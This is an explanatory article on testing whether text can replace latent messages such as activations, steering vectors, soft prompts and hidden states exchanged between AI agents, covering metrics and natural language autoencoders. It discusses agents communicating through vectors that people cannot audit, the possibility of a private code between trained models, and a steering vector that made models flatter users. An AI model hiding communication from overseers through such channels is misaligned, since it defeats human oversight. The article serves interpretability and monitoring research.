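# Round-trip tests of translating latent messages into words

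## What a latent message is and what the round trip tests

A language model takes in and produces text, but it computes with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Some of those vectors can serve as messages. An engineer can add one to a running model to change the tone of its answers, and one AI agent (a language model that works through a task step by step, often alongside others) can send another agent a vector instead of a sentence. A latent message is a vector, or a sequence of vectors, that changes what a model or another agent does and that is not text. A round-trip test checks whether words can replace it. The experimenter translates the vector into text, gives the text to the model that would have received the vector, and checks whether the model behaves as it did with the vector.

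### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token's vector, called an embedding, in a table. The embeddings then go through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96. Within a layer, an attention step moves information from the positions of earlier tokens to later ones, and a second step processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

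The layers share a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream has one vector at each token position, and every layer reads from it and adds its own output back in. Halfway up the stack, the vector at a given position is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers below. The stream does no computing of its own, and Elhage and colleagues think of it as a communication channel between layers. Because layers write to the stream by addition, an experimenter can also add a vector to it, and the later layers will read that vector along with everything else.

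An activation is the vector a model holds at one layer and one token position while it processes text. Researchers who work on communicating agents usually call it a hidden state. An activation has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, an old and small model, and can have tens of thousands in large models. The individual numbers mean little. Rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior, so no single number has to stand for anything.

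### Four kinds of latent message

The simplest latent message is an activation that a model's earlier layers produce and its later layers use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas, active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed it and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Neither state's name was in the prompt, and the intermediate step existed only as numbers inside the model.

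A steering vector comes from outside the computation. It is a direction that someone adds to a model's activations in order to change its behavior. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built one by running a model on the word "Love" and again on the word "Hate", recording the activations at a chosen layer both times, and subtracting the second from the first. They then multiplied the difference by a strength *c* and added it to the stream while the model processed a new prompt:

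*h* → *h* + *c* (*h*₊ − *h*₋)

Here *h* is the activation for the new prompt, and *h*₊ and *h*₋ are the activations for "Love" and "Hate". The model normally continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added it continued with a declaration of love. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that contained wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applied the same idea to character traits, comparing activations from responses that show a trait with those from responses that do not. Adding the vector for sycophancy made the models flatter their users.

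A soft prompt enters earlier, where word embeddings normally go in. It is a short row of vectors placed before the input, whose values are learned in training. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, used 20 vectors for each task. To make a soft prompt that sorts news stories, for instance, an engineer shows the model headlines paired with their categories and adjusts the 20 vectors until the model gives the right category. The model's weights stay the same. The trained vectors have the same length as word embeddings but need not match the embedding of any word, so one usually cannot read an instruction directly from them.

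The last kind passes between agents. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one agent plans a household task, and the system keeps the last-layer hidden state from just before each token of the plan, so an 80-token plan gives 80 vectors. A small trained adapter rescales the vectors. The second agent receives them between two marker tokens, processes them as if they were word embeddings, and acts on them. Other systems send different material, such as the KV cache, the stored attention data that lets a model look back at tokens it has already processed. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of this work, compares eighteen designs.

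Agents that talk in text leave a record that people can audit. People can't read vectors, so they want to translate latent messages into words. If words can replace the vector, people can see what passes through the channel and could even require agents to use the words instead. Otherwise, the vector influences the model in some way that people can't read, however good the translation looks.

Translating a latent message into words may lose information. Liu estimates that one token can carry at most 15 to 17 bits, while a single hidden state has a raw capacity above 40,000 bits. A hundred-token translation would therefore have room for fewer than 2,000 bits. But capacity is an upper limit, and the receiving model may use very little of it. Zhang and Emu (2026) stress in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* that a message may contain information about its sender that has no effect on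 the receiver. How much a translation needs to keep depends on what the receiver uses, which we can learn by observing it.

### The test in four steps

Suppose an agent explores a house with a kitchen, a study, a cellar and an attic, and finds a key in the cellar. It then passes one vector to a second agent, the receiver, which may search only one room.

1. **Record the receiver's behavior with the latent message.** Over 100 trials, with the key in a different room from trial to trial, the receiver goes to the right room 96 times. The experimenter also runs the trials with no message, and the receiver finds the key 25 times, as chance would predict. Without this second figure the first is hard to interpret. A receiver that always searched the cellar would do well in any house where keys lie in cellars, and then any text at all, or none, would seem to replace the vector perfectly.

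2. **Translate the message into text.** A verbalizer, which is a model that takes in the vector and writes words, produces "The key is in the cellar." It has to work from the vector alone. If it can also see the first agent's notes, it can copy the answer from them, and the text then shows what was in the notes.

3. **Remove the message and supply the text.** The vector has to go, since a receiver that still has it may simply carry on using it. Everything else stays. Zhang and Emu, who swap one latent message for another in their own experiments, keep the receiver's context, weights, prompt template and decoding procedure fixed, and require that the message be the only path between the agents that changes. The same rule applies when the replacement is a sentence.

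4. **Compare the behavior.** If the receiver now finds the key 94 times, the sentences do nearly all of the vectors' work. If it finds the key 25 times, they do none of it.

The last step compares what the receiver does with the sentence to what it did with the vector, which is a little different from checking whether it succeeds. Suppose that in one trial the vector misled the receiver into going to the attic when the key was in the cellar. A sentence that sends the receiver to the cellar improves on the message but fails to reproduce it. That may please someone who wants a better team of agents, but the success rate then overstates how much we have learned about what passed between them.

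How the experimenter puts the text back depends on the kind of message it replaces. If the message was between agents, the experimenter can send the text as an ordinary written message. If it was a soft prompt or a steering vector, the experimenter can give the text as a written instruction. Text can't directly replace an activation in the middle of a model, because the layers there work only on vectors. The experimenter then needs a reconstructor, a second model that turns the text back into a vector, and puts that vector where the original was. Replacing an activation inside a running model is called patching.

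### Plausibility, reconstruction and function

A person who cannot read the vector cannot tell whether "The key is in the cellar" or "The key is in the attic" is the correct translation, because both are believable. Language models write fluent, plausible text about almost anything, so a verbalizer that had learned what messages in this house are usually about could produce a convincing sentence from a vector of random numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a real case in which the text for an activation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", although the model's input contained nothing like it. Checking the input can catch that sort of error, but there is often nothing to check a statement about the model's internal reasoning against.

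Kongsomjit and colleagues therefore tested their translations of soft prompts by using them as prompts and measuring the model's performance on the task. On average, the translations kept 32% of the performance of the original soft prompts. This shows that they contained some real information about the tasks, but much less than a reader might assume from their fluency.

In a reconstruction test, a reconstructor turns the text back into a vector, and the score measures how close that vector is to the original, regardless of how the text strikes a reader. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which train a verbalizer and a reconstructor together to raise this score, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce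 Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They point out that nothing in the objective forces the text to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. An experiment on the Alignment Forum, *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, supports this. In it, one verbalizer started from deliberately false descriptions. After training, a judge model found 99.3% of its claims implausible given the source text, yet the rebuilt activations scored 0.68, against 0.70 for a verbalizer with a normal start.

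A translation can also score well on reconstruction without keeping the information the receiver needs, or score badly and still keep it. The vector in the house may hold much besides the room, such as the sender's position, the style of its last sentence, and its expected next action. Suppose the room accounts for a fiftieth of the variation among such vectors. A translation that captured everything except the room would score 0.98, but the receiver would have to guess where to go. "The key is in the cellar" might score very badly because it leaves out nearly everything else, yet still send the receiver to the right door, since the choice among four rooms takes only two bits. Liu makes the same point about compressing the data that agents exchange, where an accurate copy may preserve irrelevant state and a lossy summary may keep exactly the evidence the receiver needs.

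The functional test measures only what the receiver does. If the receiver finds the key as often with the sentences as with the vectors, the sentences are sufficient, meaning they contain enough information for this receiver to do this task. A failure is harder to interpret, because the sentence may have left out the room, or the receiver may have learned to act on vectors and handle sentences poorly.

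A sentence can be sufficient and still describe the vector wrongly. If the receiver searches whichever room a message mentions, "The lamp is in the cellar" and "The sender is standing in the cellar" will both score as well on the test as the sentence about the key. The sentence about the sender might even describe what the vector encodes better than the one about the key, if the sender always stops where it finds the key. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) describe a game in which only an inaccurate word gets the listener to the right action.

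Šekrst and Geld distinguish sufficiency from faithfulness. For them, an explanation is faithful when it correctly describes the role an internal state plays in producing the output. Their argument concerns the reconstruction score, but a description can also be sufficient without being faithful when the test compares behavior. Testing faithfulness requires a prediction that would fail if the description were wrong. In the Dallas experiment, for example, the claim that a feature stood for Texas implied that swapping it for California would change the answer. In the house example, the experimenter could leave the key in the cellar, have the first agent send its vector from the study, and see where the receiver goes. If the receiver goes to the study, the sentence about the key was already wrong when it passed the round-trip test.

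Using a wider range of tasks also helps, because each further task rules out some wrong translations that passed the earlier ones. If the receiver is asked to fetch the lamp, for example, the sentence about the lamp will send it to the cellar, while the original vector may not. A pass on one narrow task is therefore weak evidence about what a vector means, considerably weaker than a pass on many different tasks.

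## How to measure what the words keep and what they lose

A round trip gives three scores: one for the receiver with the latent message, one with the text in its place, and one with neither. Function retained is the share of the latent message's effect that the text reproduces:

function retained = (score with text − score with no message) / (score with latent message − score with no message)

Suppose the receiver answers 40% of questions correctly with no message, 80% with the vector and 60% with the text. The vector added 40 points and the text added 20, so the text retains 50% of the function. Dividing 60 by 80 would give 75%, which is much too high, because sending no message would score 40/80, or 50%, by the same method. In the example of the house with the key, the receiver succeeded 25 times out of 100 with no message, 96 with the vector and 94 with the text, so the text retains 69/71,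 or 97%, of the function. The 32% that Kongsomjit and colleagues report is a raw ratio, not corrected for the baseline, so it includes whatever the model could do with an uninformative prompt.

The share can also fall below 0 or above 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that patching can overshoot the original behavior or push the model the opposite way, and text can do the same. A text that scored 90% in the example would retain 125% of the function, which probably means that it contains something the vector did not. If the vector adds only two points, ordinary noise in the three scores can produce almost any share, so it helps to report the scores too.

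To test a model with no message, an experimenter can leave out a prompt but must replace an activation with some other vector, because the model can't run without one. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, used a vector of zeros when testing a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a short list of features from a fixed dictionary. They compared an autoencoder shared by several models with one built for each model alone. They measured next-token loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shared version raised the loss by 0.268, the dedicated version by 0.090, and the zeros by 4.823. The shared version therefore raised the loss about three times as much as the dedicated one, but it scored 96% on a scale where the zeros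 score 0% and the dedicated version scores 100%.

Activations are never all zeros in ordinary use, so some of that 4.823 may come from the input being unusual. The average activation, or one taken from a different example (a swap control), would usually be a stricter baseline.

### Equal scores can hide different answers

Function retained can be 100% even when the receiver gets different questions right with the text than with the vector. Suppose it gets 60 of 100 questions right with each, but only 20 of those questions are the same. Switching from the vector to the text then changes 40 answers from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found a milder form of this in compressed language models. Accuracy hardly changed, but some answers went from right to wrong and a similar number went from wrong to right. They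 called these changes flips and proposed counting them.

The text should reproduce the vector's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so the experimenter should compare answers item by item and judge agreement against two reference points. The upper one is how often the receiver gives the same answer when it gets the same vector twice, because a receiver that samples its answers will sometimes vary, and no translation can be expected to agree more often than that. The lower one is how often the vector and no-message runs agree, since they will match on some items by luck.

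Agreement looks only at the final choice. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities behind it. If *P* is the receiver's distribution over outputs with the latent message, and *Q* its distribution with the text, then

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs *x*. It is 0 when the distributions match, and it grows quickly when *Q* gives little probability to something *P* favors. Suppose that with the vector, the receiver gives the cellar a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three rooms 0.1. With the text it gives the cellar 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. It picks the cellar as its first choice both times, so there is no flip, but the KL divergence is

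0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 3 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.392 − 0.208 = 0.184 nats.

With no message, the receiver gives each room a probability of 0.25, and the divergence from *P* is 0.446 nats. The text reduces this divergence by 59% (1 − 0.184/0.446).

That figure overstates how much the text keeps. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, is 0.30 for the text and 0.45 for no message, so by that measure the text closes only a third of the gap. The two measures differ because KL grows roughly with the square of a small difference, so halving the difference cuts KL to about a quarter.

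Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested whether KL or total variation better predicts changed decisions, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. The share of positions at which the most likely token changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. Predicting that share from KL required taking its square root and multiplying by a factor that varied fourfold across models and texts. A KL of 0.02 may therefore correspond to many more changed decisions in one experiment than in another. Felicio altered the models by compression and noise, so the ratio of 1.05 may not hold when words replace a vector. But the problem with comparing KL across experiments should carry over, because it follows from how KL averages over tokens.

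Felicio also compared the models at each position on the same preceding text. In free generation, one different token can change all the text after it. For an agent that acts over many steps, the experimenter should also compare the actions it takes.

### The fraction of variance explained

A reconstruction test compares vectors instead. Write *h*ᵢ for the original activations, *ĥ*ᵢ for the ones rebuilt from text, and *h̄* for the average activation. The fraction of variance explained is

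FVE = 1 − Σᵢ ‖*h*ᵢ − *ĥ*ᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h̄*‖²

where ‖·‖² is the squared length of a vector, the sum of the squares of its numbers. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from their mean, and the rebuilt ones miss by 3, FVE is 0.7. A reconstructor that does worse than always guessing the mean gets a negative score.

The FVE depends on how the experimenter first scales the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale each one to length 1, so their score doesn't measure errors in length. Kim and colleagues go further and stretch the space until every direction varies by about the same amount, so directions that originally varied little count as much as those that varied a lot. An FVE of 0.7 under one scheme is therefore not equivalent to 0.7 under the other.

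Some researchers report the cosine of the angle between the original and rebuilt vectors. This score needs a correction for chance, because even unrelated activations can have a cosine above 0. Kim and colleagues got about 0.33 when they compared a rebuilt activation with one from an unrelated input. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) subtracts a chance baseline like this and rescales the result, so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match.

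### Why closeness and behavior come apart

If the rebuilt vector matches the original exactly, the model's output is unchanged, because the later layers receive the same input. For inexact copies, *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) proves that the output error is at most *L* times the reconstruction error, where *L* limits how strongly the rest of the model can amplify a difference. This guarantee is often weak because *L* has to cover the direction the model amplifies most. For a deep stack of layers, *L* is also usually calculated by multiplying the limits for the individual layers, and the result can be very large.

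In practice, the direction of the error matters a great deal. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for small errors. In suitably chosen directions, it comes to

KL ≈ ½ (*g*₁*e*₁² + *g*₂*e*₂² + …)

where *e*ₖ is the error along direction *k* and *g*ₖ is how sensitive the model's output is to that direction. FVE counts every *e*ₖ² equally. Take two directions with sensitivities of 4 and 0.001. An error of 0.1 along the first adds 0.01 to the squared distance and 0.02 nats to the KL. An error of 3 along the second adds 9 to the squared distance, 900 times as much, and only 0.0045 nats to the KL.

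Bernas and colleagues tested this by choosing what to keep in two ways. They broke activations into candidate directions, which they call concepts, and learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each, with a penalty on the total weight. One set of weights aimed to rebuild the activation. Another aimed to preserve the model's output probabilities when the rebuilt activation went back in. These are the medians over seven models, on held-out text:

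| What the weights aimed at | Weight kept | FVE | KL as a share of the model's original loss | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rebuilding the activation | 73.0% | 0.785 | 0.009 | 0.37 points |
| preserving the output | 6.6% | 0.041 | 0.020 | 0.80 points |

The second set scored barely better on FVE than the average activation would, yet the model's predictions hardly changed. A verbalization with an FVE near zero could, in principle, preserve nearly all of an activation's effect on those predictions. This does not make FVE useless, since the weights that aimed at reconstruction kept eleven times as much variance and also did slightly better on behavior. The KL figures alone don't measure how much function is retained, because that would also require the KL for a no-message condition.

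A closer vector can also give worse behavior. *Counterexamples to Local Reconstruction Gain as a Proxy for Final Fidelity* (2026) studies methods that fill in what is left out by an approximate form of attention that uses less compute. Two of these methods brought a layer's output closer to the exact one but moved the model's final predictions further away. Restoring the exact output at the same layer did help, so correcting that layer was not harmful in itself. The experiments don't show how common such reversals are.

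*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested six sparse autoencoders at one place in a small model. Reconstruction error had almost no correlation with error in predicting how the model's behavior would change (−0.11 to 0.03 across three behaviors). The sample is narrow, but the result gives no reason to use FVE as a substitute for a functional test.

### Where the loss comes from

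Take the earlier receiver again, and suppose that the message was an activation, so that any text has to pass through a reconstructor before it reaches the model. Two more runs help to locate the missing 20 points:

| What the receiver gets | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| no message | 40% |
| a vector rebuilt from the verbalization | 60% |
| a vector rebuilt from the best known text of the same length | 70% |
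| a vector rebuilt from a code made of numbers, with no words | 78% |
| the original activation | 80% |

A better translation exists that would have recovered 10 points. Replacing the original vector with any rebuilt one loses about 2 points. The remaining 8 points are an upper estimate of the loss that no text of that length could avoid, because someone may still find a better text and the reconstructor may fail to recover the answer from a text that contains it. In practice, the parts will not always add up this neatly.

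**The best known text** can come from a person or from a search. Kongsomjit and colleagues' human-written task descriptions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, measured by word overlap with the right answers, while the soft prompts averaged about 0.7 on test items. A translator that reproduced the human descriptions perfectly would therefore still have fallen far short of the soft prompts. But a person who describes a task may not know what the vector makes the model do, and a search over wordings may find a text that works better, possibly for reasons no reader could see. The optimized text shows what a string of tokens can carry, while the human-written text gives a better idea of what plain language can carry.

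**A probe on the original vector** checks whether the vector contained a fact that is missing from the words. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labeled vectors to read off one fact. If a probe finds the right room from the vector 95% of the time and the verbalizations name it 60% of the time, the verbalizer is leaving it out. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar case. A verbalizer's texts were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. A probe shows only that the information is present. If the receiver never uses it, leaving it out doesn't affect the result of a functional test.

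When the verbalizer does leave something out, the cause may lie in its training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed several kinds of information through the training of verbalizers for the model Qwen3-8B and suggest three explanations for what was missing:

- The activation may not contain it. Verbalizations got no better after early training at showing whether a misleading hint had changed the model's answer, and improvements to the method did not help either.
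- Training may not reward it. Signs of the method behind a math answer became more common at first and then rarer, even while reconstruction kept improving.
- The verbalizer may not have learned it yet. Verbalizations kept getting better at revealing a secret word for most of the training run.

Bazzani and Mossing offer these interpretations of training curves as possibilities. Which one is correct affects what to do next, since longer training would help only in the last case.

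Reading activations from the wrong layer or token position also causes losses. When Bazzani and Mossing injected a concept at layer 12, a verbalizer trained on layer 24 named it more reliably from the activations at layers 12 and 18 than from those at layer 24. Verbalizations mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the model's turn than anywhere else.

**A round trip through a vector code** tests the patching step. The experimenter encodes the activation as another list of numbers, decodes it, and patches in the result. If behavior survives, the layer, position and scale are workable, and a failure with text must come from the text or from the reconstructor that reads it. Scale is easy to get wrong because a reconstructor trained on activations of length 1 gives only a direction, and the experimenter still has to choose the vector's length.

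The best example comes from Kim and colleagues, who wanted a common format for activations from different models. They trained an encoder and a decoder for each model around a shared code of 3,072 numbers. For four models whose activations had at most 3,072 numbers, the round trip gave an FVE of 0.982 to 0.989, and next-token loss fell very slightly, by 0.01 nats or less. OLMo-2-7B has activations of 4,096 numbers, which had to be compressed to fit the same code. Its FVE was 0.734, and its loss rose by only 0.043 nats. A vector of zeros raised the same model's loss by 4.485 nats, so with zeros as the no-message condition, function retained would be about 99%.

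The four models chose the same next token as before in 97% to 98% of cases, and OLMo did in 92%, so a few token choices changed even where the average loss did not. Kim and colleagues replaced the activation only at the final position, so the model could still use everything it had stored for earlier tokens. Replacing activations at many positions would be a harder test.

When the receiver reads the text directly, as a prompt or a message, a vector code can't help, but the experimenter can test the receiver with a sentence known to be correct. If an agent reads "The key is in the cellar" and goes to the attic, it can't follow the instruction, so we can't learn much about the translation from its failures.

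### How much a text can carry

A token from a vocabulary of *V* tokens can carry at most log₂ *V* bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single it out. *StateBridge* (2026) uses a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so the limit is about 17 bits per token. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits of storage, and writing it out at that rate would take more than 3,800 tokens. The verbalizations of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use fewer than 500 tokens.

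Most of the 65,536 bits, however, record digits that make no difference to anything. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a more useful formula for the capacity of *m* vectors:

*C* = *m* · *d*ₑ · log₂ *B*

Here *d*ₑ is the effective number of directions that can vary, and *B* is the number of distinguishable values along each. If a receiver responds to 200 directions of a vector and distinguishes eight levels in each, the vector can convey at most 200 × 3 = 600 bits to it. At 17 bits per token, about 35 tokens could hold that much. A particular message may convey far less.

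Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much information a model can extract from one vector. They put a single trainable vector in front of a frozen model and adjusted it until the model could reproduce a given text with at least 99% of tokens correct. For Llama-3.2-1B, whose input vectors take up 32,768 bits, the limit was about 512 tokens from a book. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 2,120 bits, or 6.5% of the vector's storage. With random words, the limit fell to 316 tokens, but the reduction in uncertainty was about the same, at 2,265 bits. The limit therefore depends on the text's total unpredictability, and length matters only because it adds to that total. These were input vectors, each optimized for one text, whereas ordinary activations are not optimized this way.

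The same experiment shows that the figure for text is too high as well. The book passages carried only about 4 bits per token, since the model could guess much of the wording. At that rate, a hundred-token verbalization in ordinary prose would carry about 400 bits, well short of 1,700. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) found a similar gap for an agent's knowledge of its situation stored as text. In theory, 7 to 17 tokens could hold the entire state, but plain language took about 20 tokens for each component. A compact code halved that, but the model reading it made more mistakes.

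The amount of information a vector can hold may also have a limit that does not depend on how much the model has read. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the information in the hidden states of Llama 3.2-1B after different amounts of text. The estimate rose as the text grew longer and then leveled off, at a higher value in deeper layers.

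Counting bits can therefore prove a loss only in extreme cases, such as when a vector makes the receiver recite a whole page but its translation is only one sentence. In other cases, varying the translation's length is more informative. If function retained rises as the translation grows from 50 to 100 to 200 tokens, the shorter texts were too short for that verbalizer. If it stays at 50% throughout, something other than length is causing the loss.

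## Training a model to write an activation as text and rebuild it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) jointly trains a verbalizer to write an activation as text and a reconstructor to rebuild the activation from that text. An autoencoder squeezes data into a narrower form and then rebuilds it. In an NLA, the narrower form is a few paragraphs of English. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023 and called it a Consistency Lens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who mention the proposal in their acknowledgements, published a working version in May 2026 and trained it on models as large as Claude Opus 4.6.

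### From an activation to text and back

The method starts with three copies of one language model. One copy, the target, stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The other two become the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Suppose the target reads a passage about Korean history that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", partway through the name of the Joseon dynasty. The activation at that last token makes the round trip in four steps.

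1. The experimenter rescales the activation to length 1 and multiplies it by a fixed number, α.
2. The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The scaled activation replaces the placeholder's embedding, so the verbalizer processes it as if it were a word.
3. The verbalizer writes its text one token at a time, drawing each token at random according to its probabilities. The same activation therefore gives a somewhat different verbalization each time.
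4. The reconstructor receives the text and nothing else. It has only the target's layers up to the one that the activation came from. A learned affine map (multiply by a matrix, then add a fixed vector) turns its own activation at the last token into the rebuilt vector, *ĥ*.

The layers in the reconstructor are copies of the ones that produced the original activation, so it can already turn text into vectors of roughly the right kind. The verbalizer's task is harder because it receives a vector from a late layer at the bottom of its stack. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use an α far larger than the length of a normal embedding. The 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer in question works adequately. They suspect that the early layers, which can only add to the stream, barely change so large a vector, so it reaches the deeper layers mostly intact. They have not studied this closely,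 but the verbalizer is sensitive to the choice of α.

The first step discards the activation's length, so no verbalization can contain it. Models usually rescale the stream before each layer, so length matters less than direction. Length still matters somewhat, because later layers have to add more to a long vector to change its direction.

### How the pair learns

Training tries to reduce the average squared error

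*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

over many activations *h* and many sampled verbalizations of each. For the reconstructor this is ordinary regression. It has a text as input and a known vector as the right answer, and each training step adjusts its weights slightly to bring its guess closer.

The verbalizer can't learn this way. Its weights affect the error only through the words it picks, and a word can't change by a small amount, so there is no slope to follow. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and becomes more likely to produce the ones that scored well. Suppose the verbalizer writes four texts for the Joseon activation, and the vectors rebuilt from them have squared errors of 0.30, 0.34, 0.42 and 0.54. The first two errors are below the average of 0.40, by 0.10 and 0.06, so training makes those texts more likely and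 the other two less likely. The score depends only on how well the reconstructor rebuilds the activation, so nobody has to know what the activation means.

Training updates both the verbalizer and the reconstructor on every batch, and neither update has to finish before the other starts. The verbalizer's reward is computed with the reconstructor held fixed, and the reconstructor's update does not change the verbalizer. But over thousands of steps each model adapts to the other, so they could in principle develop a private code.

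In practice Fraser-Taliente and colleagues change the reward in two ways:

reward = −log(error) − *β* · KL(verbalizer now ‖ verbalizer at the start)

The logarithm makes each halving of the error count equally, whether from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.2 to 0.1. It was introduced because a few unusually long activations in Google's Gemma-3-27B produced huge errors, a problem that rescaling activations to length 1 has since removed. Informal experiments suggest that dropping the logarithm slows training but gives noticeably better writing at the same FVE.

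The second term is the KL divergence from the previous section, applied to the verbalizer's choice of words. It penalizes the verbalizer for writing differently from how it wrote at the start of reinforcement learning, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the text fluent, but it doesn't discourage false statements that the starting verbalizer might also have written.

### The warm start

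Without further training, a copy of the target model writes nonsense when given a late-layer activation in place of a word. So before any reinforcement learning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text cut off at random points. For each snippet, it listed the four or five features that a language model would be most likely to use to predict what comes next, ending with a feature about the last token. For the Joseon passage, it wrote that "Jos" needed completing and that the text was a formal chronicle of court intrigue, among other things. They then trained the verbalizer to write this list from the activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor to predict the activation from the list.

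Opus writes its summaries by reading the passage, without seeing the activation, and guessing what a model would be attending to. The verbalizer therefore starts out describing passages, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces biases of unknown kinds. They still need the warm start because, in early experiments without it, some runs collapsed into garbled text while FVE kept rising.

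*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* shows which of these biases later training removes. In one run, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to all its output, then stopped completely within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning removes text that doesn't help reconstruction, whether or not the text is true. A sentence that never varies carries no information about the activation and uses up tokens that could. The false descriptions mentioned in the first section survived because they varied with the activation.

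Another run used only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the snippet. The finished NLA reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 with the full summaries. Much of the score on this small model, Qwen2.5-7B, seems to come from getting the last few words of the input right.

### What the reconstruction scores mean

After the warm start, the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically have an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8, and each doubling of the number of training steps adds roughly the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B has an FVE of 0.752, according to its model card, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, though that was measured on the kind of text it was trained on.

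A fair amount of an activation's variance is easy to recover. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no verbalization, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An FVE that high therefore doesn't require any description of the model's internal reasoning. Small differences between projects don't mean much either, because the score depends on how the baseline is defined. According to its notes, *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, an NLA trained with a separate open implementation, would have an FVE about ten points higher under another common definition.

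FVE is more useful for following a single NLA through training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests in which they could predict some of what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation, and scores on all five rose with FVE for three Claude models. Some of the gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The relation did not hold across models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than those for the two smaller models throughout, yet it did best on four of the five tests. This comparison is loose because the targets differ, but it does not support ranking translations of different models by FVE.

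Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tests. The tests can distinguish a better NLA from a worse one, but they don't establish that the verbalization contains the information the target was using.

A verbalization takes about 500 tokens, so translating one activation per token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens. Researchers therefore have to choose a few positions to translate, and they can miss what they are looking for if they choose the wrong ones.

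### The arithmetic test

Slava Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about an activation. Cycle consistency, an idea from machine translation, means that a sentence translated into another language and back should roughly match the original. Chalnev took activations from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, halfway through the model, limited the text to 128 tokens, and rewarded the verbalizer for a high cosine similarity between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Cosine similarity ignores the vectors' lengths, as Anthropic's rescaling does.

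For the warm start, Chalnev replaced the summaries with about 50,000 examples of questions about activations and of guessing the tokens near them. The finished verbalizer mostly guessed at the surrounding text. When a passage had Alice giving apples to Bob, one description kept the structure of the event but changed the details to a girl called Sarah giving away marbles.

The average cosine was about 0.8, which is a much lower score than an FVE of 0.8, though the two are easy to confuse. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 have a squared distance of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. Vectors of length 1 have a variance of at most 1, so the FVE would be at most 0.6. If unrelated activations have an average cosine of a third, the variance is two thirds and the FVE is 0.4.

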